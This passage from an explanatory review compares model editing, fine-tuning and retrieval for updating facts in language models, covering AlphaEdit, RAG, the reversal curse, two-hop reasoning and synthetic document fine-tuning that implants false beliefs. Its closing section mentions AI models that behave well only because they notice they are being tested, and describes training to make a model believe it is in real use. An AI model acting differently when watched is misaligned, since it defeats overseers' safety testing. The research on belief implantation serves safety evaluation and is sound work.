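| MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |

AlphaEdit clearly did best, but its specificity still fell by more than 20 points. The two-number example shows how this can happen despite the guarantee. If all the sampled keys lie along the first direction, the projected edit can use only the second. The edit then has no effect on a museum with the key (1, 0). But a museum outside the sample, with the key (0.9, 0.4), gets two-thirds of the change meant for the Kestle, whose second number is 0.6. Even the sampled keys are only approximately protected, because in practice the method treats directions the keys barely use as unused.

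In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* confirmed these three scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, efficacy fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested. At 10,000, it remained at that level in two models but rose to 69% in Llama 3 and 98% in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J had really recovered or the evaluation was at fault. Damage that accumulates should not disappear when the number of edits doubles, so 5,000 is a doubtful figure for the method's limit. Llama 3's general abilities declined more steadily. By 10,000 edits, its score on the exam-style test MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

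Whether the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, where efficacy was almost 100% and specificity 80%, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, which probably breaks the assumption that a change to W passes through unaltered. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, even where their probability scores matched the original study. They could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was the cause. High efficacy shows only that the new answer has become more probable than the old one, so users cannot yet take it as evidence that an edited model writes coherent text.

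### Whether an edit has a definite target

All these scores depend on the assumption that an examiner knows which answers should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They treat editing as belief revision and list twelve unsolved problems with it, some of which concern what the edited model should believe. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Likewise, if the Kestle Museum announces only that Abbott has left, a model has to stop naming her but has no basis for naming anyone else.

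The right response also depends on background beliefs. Someone who learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should reconsider how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about the new probability. An edit is usually just a pair of phrases, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", without the source, date or surrounding conversation that people use to decide what a claim means and whether to trust it. Developers may want a model to accept their corrections and resist users' false claims, but the pair alone is not enough to tell which of these it is.

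Other problems concern the model. A language model trained on many people's writing might represent the beliefs of different authors in different contexts, in which case an edit doesn't specify whose beliefs to change. If the model is more like a database, keeping its contents consistent is the developers' job. Even if it has beliefs of its own, its training may never have taught it to revise them, because the training text was fixed. Hase and colleagues acknowledge some evidence to the contrary, which is that fine-tuned models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. A model can also express confidence through the probability of its answer or by adding words such as "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without changing the other.

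To get a definite target, they built a small artificial world. They took people, places and properties from the public database Wikidata and generated a training text of 204 million tokens in which some properties made others likely. A person's school, for example, affected their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text and calculated the correct beliefs separately with Bayesian statistics, using

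p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school | person)

with the sum running over schools. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that a woman attended school B, where 60% of former students are politicians, and leaves 5% for school A, where 10% are. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 58%. The researchers edited the model by training a rank-one change to its feed-forward layers. The edited model always gave the new school. In cases where the most probable occupation should also have changed, it gave the correct one 1% of the time.

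The model was tiny and had not learned to reason with words such as "and" and "not", so the 1% figure is weak evidence about large models. But the experiment does show that the usual scores can miss a failure, because an edit can reach 100% efficacy and leave similar subjects unchanged while the model's other information about the same person stays out of date.

Several of the twelve problems affect anyone who learns something new, whatever the method. Adding a page to an index doesn't settle what follows from Abbott's departure either. Some edits do have a clear target, as when the museum's rules say that the director signs loan agreements and Lund becomes director. The narrower advantage of an index is that the operator can specify exactly what it should contain, including a date and a source, and check that it does. Hase and colleagues mention earlier critics, Pinter and Elhadad (2023),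 who proposed updating document stores instead of editing models, but Hase and colleagues consider editing necessary because developers need to be able to control individual beliefs in a model.

### Replacing a page in the index

To update the retrieval-based system, the operator deletes the old staff page's passages and their vectors, then indexes the new page, ideally with its date and source. Each new or corrected passage needs a new vector. If the operator corrected a passage but kept its old vector, the system would still match queries against the old text. Replacing the embedding network takes more work because vectors from different networks are not comparable, so the operator has to embed every passage again.

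In a 2020 paper, Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing their system's index changed its answers, even though the weights stayed the same. They asked the system who held each of 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Accuracy was 70% for the 2016 leaders with an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% for the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The update was unusually clean because the researchers replaced the entire collection at once and asked only direct questions.

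Most operators replace a few files at a time, and can easily miss an old copy. The museum's staff list may also appear in an annual report, a press release and a saved copy of the website. Parts of a replaced file can also survive, because an index holds each file as many separate passages and the program must find every passage from the old version. If the new version is shorter and the program overwrites passages by number, the last passages of the old version will remain.

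The search can also miss the new page. Suppose the page announces that Peter Lund "now leads the museum", while the user asks for the "director". An older page that uses the word "director" could rank higher and keep the new one out of the context. The answer would then be wrong, and an operator who checked only that the new page was in the index would not notice.

If the search finds both versions, the system has to choose between them. Under the formula that Lewis and colleagues used, retrieval scores can determine the choice. Suppose the old page receives a probability of 0.52 and the new one 0.48, and the generator assigns a probability of 0.95 to whichever name is on the page it reads. Abbott gets 0.494 and Lund 0.456, so the system names Abbott because her page resembles the question slightly more. A system that puts both pages in one context can compare their dates if the text includes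 them. But if the date was at the top of the page and the program split the page below it, the passage that names the director has no date.

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, point out that embeddings often represent dates poorly, so a vector search has trouble distinguishing events at different times. They cite a benchmark named HoH, which found that current RAG systems struggle with outdated information. Their own system, Chronos, stores a date with each fact and ranks facts by

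score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−Δ/180)

where Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period the question asks about. Suppose a user asks who directs the museum today. The old staff page is 360 days old and has a similarity of 0.84, while the new page dates from today and has a similarity of 0.80. The old page scores 0.66 and the new one 0.85, so the dates reverse the order.

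The same formula can rank lasting facts too low. If the museum adopted its rules five years ago and they are still in force, a rules page with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.60. An exhibition notice published today with a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.625 and could displace the rules page. The date on a page records when somebody wrote it, which is a poor guide to whether it is still true. An operator could avoid the problem by recording when each page is valid, but someone would have to keep those records up to date too.

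### Direct comparisons

The studies so far test each route by itself. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared fine-tuning and retrieval on the same facts. They collected Wikipedia's accounts of events in the United States in 2024, which were not in the training data of any of the three models they tested. Two other language models wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about the events, each meant to require more than one fact. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

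| Model | No update | Fine-tuned on articles | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 33% | 39% | 75% | 88% |

The comparison between retrieval and fine-tuning on the articles is the fairer one, because both used the articles unchanged. Retrieval won by more than 30 points with each model. The fine-tuned model in the last column was trained on questions that came from the same passages as the test questions, though different models wrote the two sets. It had therefore already been trained on the events in the test, as well as on the multiple-choice format, so its lead doesn't show that fine-tuning on documents beats retrieval.

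The questions are also easier to answer with documents than the term "multi-hop" suggests. The models wrote them from 200-token passages, so the facts each question combines were usually close together in the source. But in the museum example, the director's name and the signing rule are on different pages. Most of the events were also new to the models, and learning a new fact is a different task from replacing an old one.

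Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, examined why training on documents works so poorly. They used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, with four questions about each, and a version of Llama 2 whose training data ended in September 2022. Training on the original articles brought a modest improvement. They then added up to 40 generated variations of each article, some simplified, some in the style of an encyclopedia, some deliberately dense, and some in question-and-answer form.

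Accuracy rose steadily with the number of variations. With all four styles, it was close to the accuracy of a system that retrieved the best-matching whole article. Without the question-and-answer style, it was close to that of a system that retrieved five shorter passages. The result helps to explain why the fine-tuned models in the multi-hop study, trained on one wording of each article, did poorly. It also fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that models learn facts better from varied text than from repetition. GPT-4o had written both the test questions and some of the variations, which could have made them too similar. But when Llama 2 wrote its own variations, leaving out the question-and-answer style, it did about as well as with GPT-4o's.

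Abonizio and colleagues also checked for damage on seven unrelated tests. A little training raised the average score, and more variations tended to lower it again. Retrieval seemed to do more harm than most of the training methods, but this was because the researchers placed retrieved news articles in front of every unrelated question, including questions about everyday physics. A system that retrieves only when necessary would avoid much of that loss, and switching off the search would remove it. A developer can't undo forgetting in the weights without going back to a saved copy of the model.

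Retrieval was easy in that study because there were only 117 articles to search. In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) used about 170,000 Chinese and English news documents from after their model's training cutoff. They added a second set of feed-forward weights to hold the news and left the original ones unchanged. They then trained the model to write out a relevant fragment from memory before answering, rewarding it for both the correct fragment and the right answer. They report that it matched strong retrieval systems in accuracy and ran 3 to 19 times faster. Weights can therefore hold a large body of news in usable form, but correcting an article would still require more training, whereas an index needs only the new passages.

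Liu and colleagues tested facts that change repeatedly. Their benchmark has 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, about matters such as company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy. One series tracks the world's richest person, a title that passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. Some questions are about one date and others about several, such as who held the title at any point in 2024. A third group combines facts about different subjects. The benchmark also includes questions about events before 2024, and general questions that the updates should not affect. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in percentages.

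| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Plain RAG | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |

ROME and MEMIT did worse than no update at all, partly because they were not built for what the benchmark tests. ROME computes its key from the subject's name. If the subject is "World's Richest Person", each new date has nearly the same key as the last, and the new value replaces the old one. MEMIT's definition of a valid batch rules out two different answers for the same subject and relation. Liu and colleagues show the result with WISE, an editing method designed for repeated changes. After the edits, the model named Musk as the richest person on five different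 dates in 2024, but he was the richest on only two of them. This would be less of a problem for a developer who wants the model to know only the current holder, though worse answers about earlier years would still matter.

The adapter learned most of the individual facts but could rarely combine them. It also lost 11 points on events before 2024. Plain RAG lost 35 points on the same questions, for a different reason. Its index contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, and its prompt told the model to use nothing else, so the model did not use the older facts still in its weights. A test of Chronos with GPT-4o supports this explanation. Chronos normally prompts the model to recall relevant history from its weights. When the researchers removed that step, accuracy on events before 2024 fell from 64% to 6%.

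Plain RAG's weakness on questions about several dates comes more from the search. The system retrieved four entries per question. The series on the world's richest person has seven, and only one names Bezos, so a search could easily leave him out of the answer for 2024. Retrieving more entries would help, and a second search might too. When the system could search again after reading the first results, accuracy rose from 40% to 47% on questions about several dates and from 17% to 32% on questions about several subjects, but it fell from 80% to 65% on questions about one date.

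The benchmark favours retrieval because its index consists of 513 short, correctly dated statements, with none of the stale copies and missing dates that an operator would find in a museum's files. On questions that combine several subjects, plain RAG with GPT-4o answered 25% correctly and Chronos with the same model answered 71%, although both drew on the same store of facts. Chronos searched separately for each subject, looked for missing evidence and sorted the facts by date before the model answered. There are only 59 of these questions, so each one counts for almost two percentage points, but the gap is too large to be an accident of sampling.

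## What each system can infer from the same fact

The Kestle Museum's new staff page lists Peter Lund as the director. It follows that Lund now signs loan agreements, Abbott no longer does, and a borrower should look for Lund's name on next month's contract. A system can state the new fact correctly and still get these consequences wrong. A model can state the fact by reproducing an association from its training or copying a phrase from a page. But to infer a consequence, it has to apply the fact, often together with another, to a question that its training never covered.

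### Turning a fact round

The simplest inference is to reverse a fact. Anyone who learns that Joan Abbott directs the Kestle Museum can answer both "What is Joan Abbott's job?" and "Who directs the Kestle Museum?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that language models often answer only one of the two correctly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

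When a question followed the training order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the order was reversed, accuracy was about zero. The correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the models had not learned even a weak link in that direction. Without changing the weights, the researchers then put each statement in the context with three worked examples of the task. GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed between 97% and 100% of the statements.

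The fine-tuning loss helps explain the failure. Training on "Joan Abbott is the director" raises the probability of "the director" after "Joan Abbott", but the loss has no term for the probability of "Joan Abbott" after "the director". When the sentence is in the context, the model can use both the name and the description, so their order matters much less.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. After training on facts in one direction, the model gives every candidate for the reversed answer the same score. Adding sentences with no information in them, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", makes the right candidate score highest. The reason is that training tends towards the weight matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values)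 that still fits the data. Take a two-by-two matrix whose columns stand for the person in the question and whose rows stand for the answer, with Alice first and Bob second:

[ 1  x ]
[ 1  1 ]

"Alice's husband is Bob" puts a 1 in the lower left cell, and the two identity sentences put 1s on the diagonal. The remaining cell, x, represents the link from Bob to Alice. The norm is √5, or about 2.24, if x is 0, and 2 if x is 1. Training favours the smaller norm, and so favours filling in the reversed fact. In an experiment with a pretrained model of a billion parameters, adding the identity sentences raised success on reversals from near zero to about 50%.

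A model that answers in both directions may still store the fact twice. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden parts of sentences. On the invented celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy to 86% for one model and 45% for another. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, the representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not detect the link between them. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two entries, though their tests could miss a more complicated connection. If they are right, a later correction could change one entry and leave the other unchanged, as with the separately held sentences in Abe's belief base.

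The problem is easier to see with rarer facts, because well-known facts usually appear in training data in both orders. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. A fair test also requires that the reversed statement follow from the original, a condition that *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes explicit. For example, "Joan Abbott is a trustee" does not imply that the trustee is Joan Abbott.

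### The same facts in context and in training

GPT-3 reversed facts in context almost perfectly, but its test was easy because it saw one relevant statement at a time, while the fine-tuned models had to learn the whole collection. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or placed the set in its context, then asked the same questions. Most of the facts were about invented words, so the model could not answer from earlier knowledge.

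One set contained a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another contained pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The largest set described 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers kept the structure of real-world facts, such as that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. They presented these facts in 2,200 short articles and tested reworded facts, reversed facts, two-step deductions, and categories for which the articles gave only the parent category.

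On all these sets, the model did better with the documents in context than after fine-tuning, but the margin varied widely. On the celebrities from the 2023 study, it was almost perfect in context and near zero after fine-tuning. On the two-premise deductions, it made some correct inferences after fine-tuning and many more in context. The advantage of context was smaller for reversed comparisons of nonsense words. For the categories with a single stated fact, context hardly helped.

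Fine-tuning also did better than the 2023 study would suggest when a fact belonged to a larger set of related facts. In the set of 110 categories, the fine-tuned model reversed facts more often than chance. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may never reverse that sentence, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it could still infer from that that eagles are birds. A museum's files contain many such connections, so a test on isolated sentences probably understates what a fine-tuned model could infer from the files.

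The two conditions did not match exactly for the largest sets. For those, the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the context, because the documents repeated one another and longer contexts interfered with the model's answers. Leaving out the rest could have removed facts the model needed, which would put the context condition at a disadvantage. But it also means the result applies to a context short enough for the model to use well. The researchers tested only Gemini models.

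Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by giving a model the training documents in context, prompting it to write out what followed from them, and adding these inferences to the training text. The fine-tuned model then did better on every type of question, and in many cases outperformed the model with the documents in context. So weights can hold the consequences of a fact if the training text includes them.

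A related experiment separates reciting a fact from using it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small models on codebooks that each replace 40 symbols with others. The models learned to recite every codebook and practised encoding messages, but for some codebooks the practice messages left out certain symbols. A model could recite the entry for an omitted symbol and could encode that symbol when the codebook was in view, but it almost always failed to encode it otherwise.

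When the researchers supplied a relevant document along with some irrelevant ones, the models encoded the missing symbols well and reversed facts that a model working from weights alone could not. But the models had to learn how to use a document from training texts that showed a definition and its use together, or a fact and its reverse. Without such texts, models with retrieval reached only about 6% on the codebooks and 12% on reversals.

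### Combining two facts

A two-hop question is one that combines two facts, such as who signs the Kestle Museum's loans. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested two-hop questions about invented people. One fact named a person's spouse, another gave the spouse's city of birth, and the two never appeared in the same document.

Researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question that combined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 pairs. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and combined them well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did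 no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order of the layers. A model processes its input layer by layer, so if it stores the spouse's birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage, it reaches the birthplace before it has identified the spouse. The researchers forced Llama 3 to store the marriages in earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect instead that the internal state that makes a model write the spouse's name may not be the state that looks up facts about the spouse. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research that is consistent with this explanation, in which models often identify the linking person or thing but their later layers fail to use it.

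The models did better than chance, however, when both facts were in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. Llama 3 also succeeded on about 20% of questions when only the first fact was invented. For example, after training on the statement that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, it might correctly answer a question about who created that language. When asked directly, it gave about 65% of the real facts correctly, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

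Newer models combine familiar facts more often. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without writing out steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly when a question needed two facts and 34% when it needed three. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The models had learned all these facts in their original training. Facts from a small museum's staff page are more like the invented marriages, because they are added later by fine-tuning.

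The ability can also disappear while direct answers stay the same. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed small models that could learn to answer two-hop questions. When they trained these models to predict every token, as developers train language models, two-hop accuracy rose and then declined, though the models could still recall both facts throughout the decline.

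Having the facts in context doesn't guarantee success either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Even models with 8 billion parameters got only about 50% right, where guessing would get 33%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. These models trained on a trillion tokens, far fewer than commercial models do, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. But they show that a model can have both facts in its context and still fail to combine them.

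### Consequences that an edit leaves behind

A model that holds a fact also holds some of its consequences, and an edit has to change those too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of this, RippleEdits, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The edited model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, give the profession of Prince's sibling, and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson", his full name. The edit should not change his mother or remove his other siblings.

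The researchers counted only edits that worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions whose supporting facts the model already knew. Even so, the edited models averaged between 38% and 66%. Every method scored at least 87% on alternative names, which raised the average. With GPT-2 XL, the ROME method scored 27% on logical consequences and 38% on questions that combined the edit with another fact.

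The comparison method left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by 29 points on average with LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, and by more than 10 points with the larger GPT-NeoX. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, 71% of those with the fact in context were non-answers such as "unknown", compared with 45% after ROME. ROME more often left the old answer in place or produced a wrong one, which is riskier than a non-answer for someone about to sign a contract.

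Even with the new fact stated in context, GPT-3 scored only between 31% and 69% on logical consequences, partly because it often declined to answer. The scoring also makes methods hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which still uses RippleEdits, warns that each method's score covers only the edits it made successfully. In its tests, that number ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100. The 2023 comparison has the same weakness, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

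### Thinking before answering

If a model can combine facts once it writes them down, training it to write them down should help. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They first fine-tuned the model on articles about invented categories. They then trained it on a few examples of useful reasoning, which involved recalling relevant facts, self-questioning and checking the answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to 974 questions.

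On two-step deductions, the model then did about as well as one with all the training documents in its context. The comparison models without written reasoning also went through reinforcement learning, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The gain also carried over to a second set of categories, which the model had learned only from articles. Adding inferences to the training text for the first set didn't improve results on the second. If a museum's facts keep changing, a developer who relies on added inferences has to generate them for each new fact, while a model trained to reason in writing can also draw inferences from facts it learns later.

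The researchers distinguished pure reversals from cases where the model could reach the answer by another route. On pure reversals, it still scored well below the model with documents in context. When it did succeed, it avoided reversing the fact. Asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled one name after another and checked the facts it had learned about each. Every check went from name to description, the same direction as in training. This method fails if the model never recalls the right name, and its checks were often unreliable.

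### Who signs the loans after the director changes

Suppose the museum has replaced the staff page in the index, and the developer has fine-tuned the weights-based model on the new page. A borrower asks both systems who signs the Kestle Museum's loan agreements.

The weights-based model has to recall the name from the post, although the page gives them in the opposite order ("Peter Lund, Director"). It also has to combine the name with a signing rule that it learned from another document. If it answers at once, "Joan Abbott" is a likely answer. If it first writes that the director signs, it can then reach Lund if it can recall him from the post. The developer can make that more likely by training on sentences in both orders.

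The developer could also add "Peter Lund signs loan agreements" to the training text, and the experiments with added inferences suggest that this would work. But the developer would have to correct that sentence too when Lund leaves, so the two systems could give the same answers now and different ones after the next change. None of these experiments tested a model after such a change.

The retrieval-based model has the easier inference if both pages reach its context. A search for "loan agreements" will probably find the rules but could miss the staff page, which doesn't mention them. Suppose the search finds the rules 95% of the time and the staff page 60% of the time, independently. It then finds both 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of the time. Even a model that always inferred Lund's name correctly from the two pages would succeed only that often. A weights-based model that inferred the name correctly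 70% of the time would do better. *Latent learning* doesn't cover this problem, because its retrieval always supplied a relevant document. After reading the rules, the model could recover many of the missing pages with a second search for the director's name.

The operator could instead fetch more passages with every question. This would make the staff page more likely to be included, but it would also give the model more text to search and more chances to pick up an outdated name. Unfamiliar names may add to the difficulty caused by long contexts, since Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash got much worse at reversals in context when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. But a smaller version of the model did better after fine-tuning than with the documents in its context on some questions, such as those that require a deduction from two facts, as the signing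 question does.

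## Whether a model believes a fact it is only shown

A model can name Peter Lund as director, and even work out that he signs loan agreements, without treating either fact as something it knows. It might just be going along with the document in its context, and drop the fact when a user objects. Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed, so *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a working definition in which a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it believes it.

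### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. They measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality, which means using a fact where nobody mentions it, separates belief from parroting. One of the false facts in the study was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether models used this fact unprompted, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget question is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several assumptions. The answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

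Robustness is whether the model still treats the fact as true when challenged. A model could apply a fact widely and still be pretending, so the researchers checked that their tests would expose this by telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In one robustness test, a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model that it has just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In others, the model must find the errors in a text that assumes the fact, or a second model argues against the fact for four turns.

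The researchers also tested internal representation because training could make a model act as if a fact were true without representing it as true. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. If h is the list of activations at the end of a statement, the probe computes w·h + b and classifies the statement as true when the result is positive. They fitted w and b on ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probe to the implanted ones.

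### Implanting 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
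| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of a year might change, and the description can specify whether it does. This partly addresses Hase and colleagues' objection that an edit on its own leaves its consequences undefined.

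The researchers used three methods to put facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes single associations, so they had to break each fact's description into short claims. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained the model on many generated documents written as if the fact were true.

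In the SDF recipe, a language model lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and proposes specific documents of each type. It then writes, criticises and revises them. The resulting 40,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each, cost roughly $80 per fact with the model the researchers mostly used. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an adapter on everything with the usual next-token loss. They also began each synthetic document with a fixed label, which they left out of the loss. Without the label and the web pages, the trained model brought up the fact in answers to distantly related questions. Adding both taught it to write about the fact mainly after seeing the label, and it still learned the documents' content.

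The prompted and SDF models both did well on generality, except with egregious facts. A belief could affect answers on distantly related topics. For example, a belief about gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one claim or consequence without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. Because AlphaEdit was built to edit single associations, it was likely to struggle with several paragraphs, so this result is little evidence of how well it can replace one name.

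The prompted model's belief in the fact fell substantially when the researchers told it to reason from first principles, and it often abandoned the fact in debate. The SDF models' belief barely changed under the same instruction, and in debate they often argued back, citing details from the synthetic documents. Egregious facts were again the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

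More reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in SDF facts either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length, and made it think for up to 1,200 tokens about possible contradictions. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Written reasoning helped other models derive consequences, but it is less useful when the starting point is false and the model doesn't question it.

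The probe results are less clear. The standard probe classified most prompted facts as true, as it did most SDF facts, and classified the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then ran a stricter test on a smaller model, implanting 20 false facts and 20 true ones and leaving another 20 alone. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 at a time and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the false facts as false, but missed all the SDF facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The model may still believe a fact that the probe classifies as false, because the probe may have picked up traces of the wording in the synthetic documents, which used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

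So the evidence that a prompted model doesn't believe the fact comes mostly from the challenges, which are harder to interpret when the fact is in the prompt than when it is in the weights. The fact and the challenge are then both in the model's context, and a model that gives up the fact may just be following the newer instruction, regardless of what it represents as true. The result still predicts how such a model will behave with an insistent user, which is what a museum would care about.

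A model can treat the same text very differently in training and in context. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every synthetic document, saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false. But training on them still made the model believe the false claims, and the warning weakened its belief only in the egregious ones. If the Kestle Museum trained a model on its old staff pages, a note at the top marking them as out of date might not stop the model from learning Abbott's name.

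A new director is a plausible fact, so SDF would probably implant Lund's name well. But the facts in the study typically took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, whereas an index needs only one new page. Variety also mattered. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the generality tests.

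### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF requires a new training run for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these with a single run that trains a model to believe any fact a developer puts inside a tag in the system prompt. They wanted to use this in safety tests to make a model believe it is in real use, because a model that notices a test may behave well for that reason.

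Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, places a fact f in the tag and follows it with a synthetic document d that takes the fact for granted. Training minimises the fine-tuning loss over the document's tokens, with the fact in view:

L = −Σ log p(dₜ | f, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁)

In ordinary SDF the formula has no f, so the model can predict the document well only by storing the fact in its weights. Here the fact is already in the context, so training on thousands of different facts can instead teach the model a general habit of writing as if whatever is in the tag were true. The researchers included some true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, to keep the model from mentioning the tag's contents in every answer.

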